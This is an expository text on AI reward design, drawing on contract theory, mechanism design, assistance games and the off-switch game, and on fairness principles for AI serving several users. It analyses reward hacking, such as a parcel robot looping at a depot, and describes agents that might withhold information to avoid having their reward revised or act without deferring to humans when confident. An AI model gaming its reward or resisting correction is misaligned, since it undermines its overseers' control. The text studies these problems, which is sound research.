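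Suppose a company pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in her path. Her contract has no term about vases, but she walks around it. A robot that receives the same payment per box has no reason to avoid it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute the difference to the implied terms of human contracts. If the worker breaks the vase, a court may make her pay for it, her employer may dismiss her, other employers may hear about it, and she may feel ashamed. Her employer is willing to sign a contract that covers so little because he knows she can predict all this before she acts.

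According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, an AI agent that fills gaps in this way would have to predict which actions a community would condemn in the circumstances and count that condemnation against an action. They consider writing the norms into the reward as hopeless as writing a complete contract. For example, nobody would mind a broken vase if the boxes held equipment for trauma patients, unless the vase was sacred, in which case even the patients might object strongly.

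Language models can now often predict such judgements, which nobody could assume in 2018. But the parcel robot's loop at the depot earns 5.3 whether or not the robot can predict that customers will complain, so the designer still has to specify a reward that turns the predicted complaint into a lower return.

Contract theory also covers how to reward work that is only partly measurable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite Holmström and Milgrom (1991), who explain why a school might pay teachers a fixed salary rather than by test scores. Paying for scores would draw effort away from things that tests don't measure, such as creative problem-solving. Similarly, the designer of a self-driving car can reward speed less than they could, so that a less reliable reward for considerate driving has some influence.

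This advice needs care when applied to AI agents, because a teacher on a fixed salary may still care about creativity, but an agent has no motive apart from its reward. As the previous section showed, halving every reward leaves the agent's preferences unchanged. Weakening the incentive for speed therefore has an effect only if the reward function contains another term that competes with speed.

Another remedy from economics is to sell the firm to the agent, who then bears all the consequences of her decisions. For an AI agent, this would mean giving it the true human utility function, which the designer cannot write. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a partial version, in which a system that tags photographs on a social network could also receive rewards that depend on the network's size, its advertising revenue and bad publicity. Offensive tags probably affect all of these, even if no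 one thought to penalise them.

### The reward as a payment rule

Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules that will produce it. The designer commits to the rules first. Each player has private information, such as how much she values an item, and sends a report. The rules then turn the reports into an outcome and a payment for each player. A mechanism is incentive compatible if no player can gain by reporting falsely.

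Garrido-Merchán illustrates this with an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values the item at 10 and the best rival bid is 7. If she honestly bids 10, she wins and is 3 better off. Bidding 12 has the same result, and bidding 5 loses the item. If she values the item at 5 instead, an honest bid loses and costs her nothing, while a bid of 8 wins an item worth 5 to her for a price of 7. An honest bid is never worse than any other, because her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays if she wins.

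Garrido-Merchán treats reward design as mechanism design with a single player. The designer commits to a reward function, which serves as the payment rule, and the agent responds with the policy that maximises it. Reward hacking is then a failure of incentive compatibility. If the designer rewards pick-ups, the parcel robot's best response is the loop at the depot, but if she rewards first arrivals, its best response is the behaviour she wants. In this scheme, potential-based shaping is the set of changes to the reward function that never alter the best response.

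RLHF fits the same pattern. The designer chooses a reward model r and a weight β, and training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL measures how far the model's behaviour departs from that of a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. Garrido-Merchán compares the penalty to a limited-liability clause because it limits how far the agent can exploit mistakes in r.

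The auction also suggests that designers should keep the calculation of the reward beyond the agent's influence. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite the case of a repair shop that pays its mechanics for each completed repair. The mechanics also decide which repairs a car needs, so they can raise their pay by misleading customers.

The analogy is weaker than these examples make it look. The parcel robot doesn't report anything, so its case is closer to what economists call moral hazard, in which the principal cannot control the agent's actions directly and pays for a measured result. Employees' contracts in such cases have to balance incentives against insurance because employees dislike risky pay, whereas a robot's attitude to risk is whatever its designer writes into the reward.

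Mechanism design takes the players' preferences as fixed. A bidder wants the item before anyone designs the auction, and she can decline to take part if she dislikes the rules. An AI agent has no earlier preferences for the designer to accommodate. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) conclude that misalignment in AI comes entirely from the designer's inability to convey what she wants, since a designer who could state the correct reward could simply program it. An auctioneer knows what outcome he wants but lacks information about the bidders, while the designer of an AI agent controls the agent's preferences but cannot fully describe the outcome she wants. Theorems about eliciting honesty, including Gibbard's on voting, therefore apply more directly to the people whose judgements go into a reward than to the agent.

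This reversal assumes that training gives the agent the preferences in the reward function, which it may not do. Suppose every address in the training warehouse has a blue door. A policy of taking parcels to their addresses and a policy of taking them to the nearest blue door may earn the same reward there, in which case the reward would not favour either. On a real street, only the first policy is useful. The payment rule is incentive compatible in this example, and correcting it further would not help, so the designer needs training warehouses with doors of other colours.

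Once training has given an agent some objective, however, mechanism design becomes more relevant. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a conflict of interest can arise as soon as the agent's reward function differs from what its designer values. An agent that predicts its reward will be revised could withhold information to prevent the change. The designer then faces a player with its own aims, much as an employer does.

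### Assistance games

In the contract and mechanism models, the agent acts on a finished reward. In an assistance game it knows from the start that it doesn't have one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the model in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. (Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour, assuming that she acts nearly optimally.) The game proceeds as follows:

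1. Chance draws a starting state and a parameter θ, which describes the human's goal. Both players know the probabilities, but only the human sees θ.
2. At each step both players observe the state and choose actions. The reward R depends on the state, both actions and θ, and it counts equally for both players.
3. The robot observes what the human did, updates its beliefs about θ, and the next step begins.

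A solution to the game is a pair of policies, one for the human and one for the robot, with the highest expected return. The robot's objective is always to maximise the human's reward, and it learns what that reward is during the game. If it watches someone make coffee every morning, it should infer that she wants coffee and make some for her, rather than adopt the goal of getting coffee for itself.

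Finding the best pair of policies is usually very hard in games where players have different information. Here it is easier, because the players' information differs only in θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair depends only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ. The proof assumes that the players can coordinate perfectly before the game starts. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) instead studies a repeated game in which both players must learn their policies, and compares their total reward with a fixed fraction of what the best pair could have earned. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) extends the model to several humans, who may then have reasons to mislead the robot.

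Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which value is correct. The robot can act, abstain, or propose the action and let her decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses this choice.

| | If the action is worth +1 | If the action is worth −2 | Expected value |
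|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Asking is worth 0.6 because the human approves the action only when it benefits her. The next best option is to abstain, which is worth 0, so the robot should ask as long as asking costs less than 0.6. For an action of uncertain value U, the general formula for the gain is

min{ E[U | U > 0]·P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0]·P(U < 0) }

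which here is the smaller of 0.6 and 0.8. The 0.6 is the benefit that the robot would miss by abstaining, and the 0.8 is the harm it would avoid by not acting at once. If the human decides rationally and the robot thinks that the action could be either good or bad, the gain is always positive. The same calculation applies when the human's way of refusing is to switch the robot off, so a robot in this position has a reason to leave its off switch working.

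This result requires more than uncertainty about the reward. A robot that cannot learn anything more about the reward may as well use the average, −0.2, and abstain. Her answer must also depend on what the action is worth to her. If she decides by tossing a coin, asking is worth −0.1, so the robot does better to abstain.

### When the model of the human is wrong

Suppose the human answers wrongly with probability e, whatever the stakes. Asking is then worth 0.6 − 1.4e, which is negative when e exceeds about 0.43. Suppose also that asking lowers the payoff by 0.5. A robot that assumes she never errs expects to gain 0.1 by asking. If she errs one time in five, asking is worth 0.32 before that reduction, so the robot loses 0.18 on average.

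Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a milder model in which the human makes fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. She allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the action's utility to her and a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 1, she allows the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, and asking her has an expected utility of about 0.34.

A confident robot has much less reason to ask. If it puts the probability that the action is good at 0.99, acting is worth 0.97 and asking at most 0.99, so it will act without asking if it thinks the human errs more than 2% of the time. This may be right when a driverless car is taking a toddler to preschool, which is Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of someone who should not have an off switch. But if the robot is mistaken and the true probability is 0.6, it takes an action worth −0.2 on average without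 asking. The robot therefore has little incentive to defer when it is confident and wrong, which is a case where people would most want it to. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that, when the human's rationality is limited, a robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her utilities. It warns against building AI systems on machine-learning models that fail to represent uncertainty.

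In longer games, the human may act differently when she knows the robot is watching. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1. The robot would then infer that she prefers staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In equilibrium, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92.

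Her choice to make two staples therefore indicates that θ is below 0.5 if she is ignoring the robot, and below about 0.45 if she is teaching it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) observes that the robot's new belief depends on her entire policy as well as on the action it saw. A robot that is wrong about her policy will misinterpret her actions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested teaching with simulated humans and robots on a grid. The human steered for the first half of each run, and the robot then had to collect reward alone from a random starting point. With 500 random reward settings in each condition, the robot did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations that simply maximised reward. Its losses were smallest when it assumed that the human was good but imperfect. A robot that assumes she acts randomly learns nothing from watching her, while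 one that assumes she acts perfectly expects the same path under many different rewards, so she cannot show which reward is hers.

### The written reward as evidence

A designer who does write a reward function also reveals something about her goal. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the robot treat her reward function as an observation and work backwards to what she wanted. They assume that she had a particular training environment in mind and chose a reward that works well there. In symbols,

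P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the expected true return, in the training environment, of the behaviour that the written reward produces. Here β measures how good she is at designing rewards. The robot combines this with its prior beliefs to get a probability for each possible true reward. If two true rewards would have led to the same behaviour in training, her choice cannot distinguish them.

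Suppose the parcel robot's designer rewards pick-ups, but tested the robot in a warehouse where it could put parcels down only at their addresses. Rewarding first arrivals would have led to the same delivery rounds there. The robot now moves to a depot where it can drop parcels anywhere, and it assigns equal probability to both goals. The returns under each goal are the same as in the previous section.

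| | If she values pick-ups | If she values first arrivals | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot loop | 5.3 | 0 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Honest round | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

A robot that maximises the average still chooses the loop, while one that plans for the worst case delivers the parcels. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this kind of worst-case planning. If the robot could ask which goal she meant, it would expect about 3.5, so an answer could add up to 0.9 to the best average it can get without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as readily as a pool of lava.

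Worst-case planning also depends on the zero point of each utility scale, which expected utility theory leaves arbitrary. Subtracting 5 from both numbers in the pick-ups column doesn't change the preferences of someone with that goal, but it lowers the worst case for honest rounds to −2.6, so the robot goes back to the loop. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points and got the best results by measuring each reward relative to the behaviour the robot would have seen in training. In the parcel example that behaviour is the honest round, so the robot delivers.

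"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The simulated designer wanted a robot to reach a target and preferred dirt paths to grass, and her training map contained no lava. In the test maps, 5% of the cells were lava. A robot that took her reward literally often drove through lava when it lay on a short route, whereas one that treated the reward as evidence of what she wanted mostly went around. The second approach worked even when the robot saw only raw sensor readings and had no category for lava. Both robots did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier trained only on the familiar terrains, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The method needs the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the candidates the robot considers.

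*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to several training environments. The designer writes a separate reward for each one, and the robot infers a single true reward from them. She does not have to find one formula that works in every environment, but the method assumes that her mistakes in one environment are independent of her mistakes in the others.

### A larger test

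Early assistance games usually had about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one in the video game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see. Both players receive a reward of 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

With a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the assistant learned almost no useful skills. Most of its guesses early in training were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such a reward could give an assistant an incentive to stop the human from building. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, predicts the plan and the human's next moves separately, then uses those predictions to search for good actions. A simulated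 human needed 245 building actions when working alone, 241 with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and 179 with AssistanceZero.

In a study, 16 people each built the same house repeatedly, alone and with different assistants in random order. They rated the assistants' helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and an expert human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were particularly impressed that when they removed a wrongly placed block, the assistant removed others like it. The imitation-trained assistant stands in for only the first stage of RLHF, so the study doesn't show that assistance games outperform RLHF as a whole.

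Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight different models of the human, and the choice of model also strongly affected how well the assistants performed. Two of the models treated people as reward maximisers and finished about 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. The assistants trained with those two performed worst. The assistants that performed best were trained with models that combined imitation of real players with some planning. From these, they chose a model for the human study that finished 44% in the same time.

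Participants saw the finished house as a transparent blueprint, so each of them knew exactly what she wanted. Assistance games assume the human has this knowledge when they let her observe the reward parameter θ. Someone who cannot decide between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician may have no settled θ for an assistant to discover, however good its model of her behaviour.

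## Principles of fairness proposed for AI rewards

Many AI systems serve several people, who may want incompatible things even when each knows what she wants. Suppose a university department uses an AI assistant to schedule its only electron microscope, which is free for ten hours this week. Ben, a professor, produces 3 units of useful results per hour. Ana, a doctoral student who is still learning the instrument, produces 1. If the reward is the sum of their results, the assistant gives Ben all ten hours, for a total of 30. The designer may have intended this, but Ana can reasonably ask what justifies a reward that leaves her no time on the microscope.

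### What the assistant should align with

Gabriel and Keeling (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, list six possible targets for alignment: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Suppose Ben tells the assistant to book him as much time as possible. Following his instructions literally would mean booking every free hour for years, though he intends the bookings to stop when his project ends. His revealed preferences are the ones his behaviour suggests, and they may include the Friday evenings he keeps booking and then missing. His informed preferences are what he would want if he knew the facts and reasoned well. He might want less time, for instance, if he knew that his samples will decay before he can use half of it. His interests are whatever is good for him, such as getting enough sleep.

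All of these are facts about Ben. The same facts about Ana would show that both want the microscope, but not who should have it. Her preferences may also be a poor guide to what she needs. If the department has turned her down for two years, she may ask for one hour because she no longer expects more, and a reward fitted to requests would count that as a small need. Values, the remaining target, concern what the assistant ought to do, so they can cover conflicts between people.

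People disagree about values. A designer who is sure she has found the right ones still can't expect to persuade everyone else, and if she builds them in anyway, she imposes them on those who disagree. The task is therefore to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* concludes that such principles should probably come from a fair process of social deliberation and have people's active endorsement.

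Its account of alignment has four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours

- itself over the user or society
- the user over society
- the developer over the user or society
- society over the user.

An AI system is also misaligned if it harms the user or society without benefiting anyone. Gabriel and Keeling do not list favouring the user over the developer as a form of misalignment. Strong privacy protection, for example, may deprive a company of valuable data, but they consider that a commercial problem.

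This depends on what "disproportionately" means, and they accept that further principles are needed to decide what is proportionate. The best-known candidate is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people may use AI as they wish unless they harm others. For Mill, harm includes damage to important interests in which people have rights. To apply the principle to the microscope, the department would first have to decide whether Ana has a right to any hours, which is the original question.

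*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) examines the relationship between developer and user. It points out that the developer chose, maintains and can revise every feature of an assistant, so an account of the assistant's behaviour alone leaves out the developer's choices. It proposes fiduciary duties, like those a trustee owes to a beneficiary, where users come to rely on an assistant over time. Such duties would protect Ana if the company that sells the scheduler favoured hours that require a paid upgrade. They would protect her less against Ben, because the company would owe him the same loyalty.

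### Why "helpful, honest and harmless" is not enough

Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, criticise two popular views, that AI should align with human intentions and that it should aim to be helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both views are incomplete and rest on the wrong kind of justification.

Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness don't determine whether Ben or Ana should get the microscope on Tuesday morning. The two users want different schedules, and whatever helps one takes time from the other. Honesty requires the assistant to tell Ana why she is last in the queue, and harmlessness requires it not to damage the microscope, but neither requirement settles whose schedule it should follow.

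A designer could fill this gap with more rules, such as giving priority to students with a deadline, but the objection about justification would remain. Ana has no reason to accept a schedule merely because its designer intended it or because most users find the assistant helpful. Gabriel and Keeling hold that an AI system's operation has to be justifiable to the people it affects, who have different beliefs about value. They would therefore align it with principles that result from a fair process, and they expect this set of principles to be fuller and to vary with the context.

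This account of what is missing is persuasive, but it leaves the difficulty of designing the process. Gabriel argues in an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences that where egalitarian norms of justice apply to an AI system, it must also meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and promote substantively fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off. A fair process can still produce a rule that fails the requirement for fair outcomes.

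### Consensus, impartial choice and voting

Political philosophy offers several ways for people who disagree about morality to settle on shared principles. One is what John Rawls called an "overlapping consensus", in which people agree on principles for a limited subject but accept them for different reasons. For example, some people support human rights because they hold life sacred, and others because rights tend to make lives go better. Human rights are an obvious basis for AI principles, but the widely accepted ones, such as protection from violence and religious discrimination, leave most decisions open. Rights to goods such as health care would guide more decisions but have less support.

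People may also agree on words while disagreeing about what they mean. A 2019 survey of 84 documents on AI ethics by Anna Jobin and colleagues found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the documents differed on how to interpret these principles, whom they apply to and how to put them into practice. The largest share of the documents came from private industry, and several regions, including Africa and Central Asia, were underrepresented.

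The same problem arises in training data. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) draws on findings that in a substantial portion of preference data, the stated principles conflict or don't favour either response, so the annotator has to decide. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) calls this freedom "alignment discretion" and compares annotators to judges, except that nobody scrutinises their decisions in the same way. It proposes ways to measure discretion and applies them to two public datasets to show how annotators implicitly rank the principles. A published list of principles doesn't reveal these rankings, because two annotators who accept the same list may rank reducing a patient's anxiety differently and so prefer different answers.

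Rawls's other device is the veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position. Suppose Ana and Ben choose a rule before learning which of them they will be. Maximising total results gives each an even chance of 30 or 0, an average of 15. Maximising the results of whoever does worse gives Ana seven hours and Ben three, so they produce 7 and 9, an average of 8. If these numbers are utilities, someone who maximises expected utility prefers the first rule. The economist John Harsanyi used this kind of reasoning to defend maximising average utility. Rawls denied that people behind the veil should rely on such probabilities, and defended priority for the worst-off. The veil removes bias, but the principle people should choose behind it depends on how they should choose under uncertainty, which is disputed.

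In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues report five studies in which a total of 2,508 participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that helped a group harvest trees. Some positions in the group had dense fields and others had sparse ones. The assistant could either maximise the group's harvest, mainly by working in the dense fields, or give priority to the worst-off. Participants who didn't know their position chose priority for the worst-off more often than those who did. Neither attitudes to risk nor political views adequately explained the difference. Participants who chose without knowing their position also mentioned fairness more often, and were more likely to keep their choice in a later round, when they knew their position and could gain by switching.

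That last result is the most useful for a designer, because people have to keep supporting a principle after they learn how it disadvantages them. However, the stakes were low, and participants chose between only two principles. The studies show that the veil changes people's choices in a predictable direction, but not that the resulting choices are right.

Social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's views into one decision, offers a third approach. A system could continually combine people's preferences, or people could vote on the principles it follows. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Raphael Koster and colleagues trained a system to find a redistribution rule that people would vote for. Players began with unequal amounts of money and decided how much to put into a shared fund, which grew and was then divided among them according to the rule.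 When human players compared the trained rule with rules that people had designed, the trained rule won a majority. It partly corrected the initial inequality and penalised players who contributed little.

The rule looks fair by many people's standards, but the training objective didn't require fairness. If a majority had preferred to take money from a minority, the same method would have learned a rule that did so.

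*Collective Constitutional AI*, by Saffron Huang and colleagues in 2024, describes an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on written rules for a chatbot, producing 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the results into a "constitution", a list of principles that guides a model's training. On tests covering nine social dimensions, the resulting model showed less bias than one trained on the developer's own principles, and it did equally well on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The models are now several generations old, but the procedure would have the same weaknesses with newer ones. The researchers chose whom to invite, which statements to discard and how to word the rest. The bias tests also don't measure whether the participants would recognise the model's behaviour as what they voted for.

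Most training involves less public participation than this. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* notes that developers often choose principles privately, and that hired raters' preferences may determine how a model treats people very different from them. Combining the raters' judgements can also let the majority's views override the minority's.

### Norms for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes replacing the attempt to combine preferences with standards suited to each AI system's social role, which all the relevant stakeholders would negotiate and agree on. It argues that combined preferences may not track people's welfare or what is acceptable to do to them, and that maximising them is computationally intractable and rewards people for misreporting. Training methods also tend to conflate a judgement about one norm with an overall preference, although an annotator may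 find an answer rude and still prefer it.

For the microscope, stakeholders could start from what they expect of a human booking officer. Such an officer honours confirmed bookings, keeps a queue, announces her reasons for exceptions and doesn't favour her friends. She can do this without estimating anyone's utility. Ana can also check whether the assistant honoured her booking, but she could hardly check whether it measured her utility correctly.

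The proposal is weaker where customary norms are unfair. If professors have always gone first, a conscientious booking officer puts Ben first. Negotiation can change the custom, but Ben has more bargaining power because he could take his grant to another department. If the parties fail to agree, someone still has to combine their conflicting opinions about norms. The proposal does lower the stakes of each negotiation, since there would be many systems with different standards rather than a single system that serves everyone.

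### Claims and lotteries

*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* applies a theory of fairness that the philosopher John Broome published in 1990. Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Someone has a claim to a good when others owe it to her. If the department promised Ana an hour, she has a claim to it. If Ben would produce more in that hour, that is a reason to give it to him, but it doesn't give him a claim.

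An assistant with ten hours to share between Ana and Ben can divide them in proportion to the strength of each person's claim. Sometimes only one slot is useful, such as the last hour before a deadline they share. Giving it to the person with the slightly stronger claim leaves the other with nothing, which is out of proportion to the difference between their claims. A lottery gives both a chance, and the person with the stronger claim can have better odds.

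*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* argues that this matters more for AI because of the systems' scale, the data they share, and "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organisations rely on the same or similar algorithms. A human scheduler who always decides close cases against Ana affects her access to one instrument. If every laboratory uses the same model and data, Ana may fall just below the cut-off everywhere. Some randomness in the decisions would prevent a small difference from excluding her completely.

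A lottery seems wrong when one claim is much stronger than the other. If two patients need the same scanner, and one may die without a scan while the other has a sore knee, few people would draw lots. Broome can accept this because he thinks other considerations can outweigh fairness. He also has to accept that leaving the scanner unused is fair when two patients have equal claims, since neither gets more than the other. A reward therefore can't consist only of fairness in this sense.

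An agent rewarded only for the final allocation also has no reason to prefer a lottery. If giving the hour to Ana and giving it to Ben have the same expected return, tossing a coin to choose between them has that return too. The designer can instead reward the agent for holding a lottery and following its result, provided the state records that result.

### Four ways from a principle to a reward

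The department can include a principle in the reward as weights on people, as the form of the welfare function, as a constraint, or as a rule about who decides. The table shows how different versions divide the ten hours, assuming the assistant books whole hours.

| Reward | Ana's hours | Ben's hours | Ana's results | Ben's results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
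| Ana's results count double | 0 | 10 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Ana's results count four times | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Maximise the lower of the two results | 7 | 3 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Plain sum, with at least 3 hours each | 3 | 7 | 3 | 21 | 24 |

The designer can give people different weights by multiplying Ana's results by some number before adding them to Ben's. Doubling her results changes nothing, because an hour of her time counts for 2 and an hour of his counts for 3. Multiplying them by four gives her all the hours. At a weight of exactly 3, the assistant is indifferent between all possible schedules, so no weight makes it prefer to share. Weights work more gradually if each extra hour produces less than the one before. Even then, a weight is attached to a person and not to the reason for favouring them. If the department favours Ana because her thesis is due, the weight should disappear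 once she submits it. The department also gives up the idea that everyone counts equally, and may have trouble explaining to Ben why he counts for a quarter as much.

The designer can treat everyone alike and change the form of the welfare function, which combines their results. Maximising the lower of the two results gives Ana seven hours and Ben three, but sacrifices almost half the total. It also penalises Ana for improving, because her share drops to five hours if she learns to produce 3 units an hour. The rule requires a common unit for both results, which their individual preferences don't provide. Other formulas sacrifice less of the total, but they also need a common unit or an agreed zero point.

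The designer can set a **constraint**, maximising total results on condition that everyone gets at least three hours. This is the natural form for a right, since no benefit to others can override it. The total is then 24 units instead of 30. Beyond three hours, however, the reward depends only on the total, so Ana has no further protection. If two more people join, the minimums add up to twelve hours, and the constraint doesn't specify how to divide the ten available. A penalty for breaking the minimum avoids that problem but weakens the right. If the penalty is 5, the assistant gives Ben all ten hours, because 30 − 5 = 25, which is still more than 24.

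A fairness principle can specify who decides. The department can let its members vote and reward the assistant for carrying out their decision. This respects their judgement but guarantees nothing about the result. If only Ana and Ben vote, they may deadlock. A technician who must stay late whenever the microscope runs might have the deciding vote, and could pick the schedule that ends earliest. If Ben's four students also vote, his laboratory can outvote everyone else. The members must then choose weights, a welfare function or a constraint, so the reward also has the drawbacks of that choice. An assistant rewarded for satisfying the voters may also have an incentive to influence what they want. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* raises this concern about powerful systems, which might shape users' goals to make them easier to fulfil.

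For this department, a minimum number of hours plus a booking queue would probably be easiest to defend, because Ana and Ben could both understand and check it. That judgement depends on there being few users and enough hours for all of them.

### Objections to fair procedures

Ana never made an agreement behind a veil of ignorance. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract is not a contract, so it cannot bind people as a promise does. A defender can reply that the veil is a way of finding good reasons, and that those reasons hold whether or not anyone consented. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, similarly favour impartial deliberation as a way to identify alignment principles. But the defender's reply gives up the appeal to consent, and Ana may dispute the reasons.

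Actual participation avoids this objection but faces others. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, argue that crowdsourcing moral judgements, RLHF and constitutional AI all fail to accommodate reasonable moral disagreement, because people who disagree with a controversial output get neither good evidence that it is right nor a good political reason to accept it. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, reply that these are techniques for putting norms into a system, and that either experts or the public can supply the norms. This is a fair point, but someone still has to choose the annotators or write the constitution, and a developer who uses RLHF without asking who should choose the annotators makes that decision by default.

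Steingrüber and Baum then examine what democratic choice might add, such as better decisions. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if voters judge independently and each is more likely right than wrong, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Three voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 65% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the figure falls to 35%. The independence condition fails when people read the same news or follow the same annotation guide. The theorem also doesn't favour the public over experts, because experts can decide by majority vote too. Finally, it assumes that there is a correct answer, but uncertainty about whether moral questions have one is part of the case for democratic alignment.

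Democratic choice may instead be needed to prevent illegitimate coercion. Steingrüber and Baum argue that a shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat is not coercive if the user can easily buy it herself or use another assistant, but may be coercive if everyone has to shop through it. By this test, the microscope scheduler has considerable power, because Ana has no other way to book. The department could reduce that power without a vote by letting her book through a person.

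When people can't easily switch to another AI system, the procedure for choosing the system's principles needs to be justified. Equal votes and inclusive discussion rest on moral assumptions that some participants may reject. Steingrüber and Baum also worry that people who disagree deeply will agree on too little to regulate a system. If experts fill the gaps, the original problem remains for anyone who disagrees with their additions. Experts can try to justify a choice despite moral uncertainty by weighting each moral theory by its plausibility and choosing the action with the highest weighted score. This method also needs justification, as voting does. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgement with public participation in some contexts, and preventing any one AI system from becoming unavoidable.

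Someone must decide who takes part before any procedure can begin. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that a transparent system that performs almost perfectly can still be misaligned because it serves one group at the expense of another. He uses "principal" to include people a system affects as well as those it works for. In his example of predictive policing, the communities most affected have the least opportunity to correct the model. A vote among police departments could follow every rule of fair voting and still exclude those communities.

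The microscope raises the same problem on a small scale. Its schedule also affects the technician, who works late because of it, and patients who may eventually benefit from Ben's research. Giving everyone affected an equal vote would let people with a slight interest outvote Ana, whose thesis depends on the result. The department could give more votes to people with more at stake, but someone would first have to measure the stakes. Putting that measurement to a vote would require deciding who may vote on it.

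## Combining several people's utilities into one reward

The microscope scheduler needed a rule for combining Ana's results with Ben's. Even if the designer knows each person's utility function, perhaps because both have answered many questions about gambles, she still has to combine the two functions into one reward. A theorem from 1955 shows that a group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities if the members and the group all satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, and it rules out some common ideas of fairness.

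### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considers several people and a group that all rank the same gambles. The group's ranking could belong to a committee, or to an AI agent that acts for everyone. He assumes that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms, that the group's do too, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is. The last condition is called Pareto indifference. It follows that

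V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ

where V is the group's utility, V₁ to Vₙ are the people's utilities, and c and the weights are constants.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little mathematics. Scale Ana's and Ben's utilities so that each person's worst outcome is 0 and best outcome is 1. By Pareto indifference, the group's utility can depend only on theirs, so write it as G(a, b) when Ana gets a and Ben gets b, with G(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two coin tosses:

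- heads gives (a, b) and tails gives (0, 0)
- heads gives (a, 0) and tails gives (0, b)

Ana expects a/2 from either toss and Ben expects b/2, so both are indifferent and the group must be too. The group's utility for a gamble is the average over its outcomes, so ½G(a, b) = ½G(a, 0) + ½G(0, b), which gives

G(a, b) = G(a, 0) + G(0, b)

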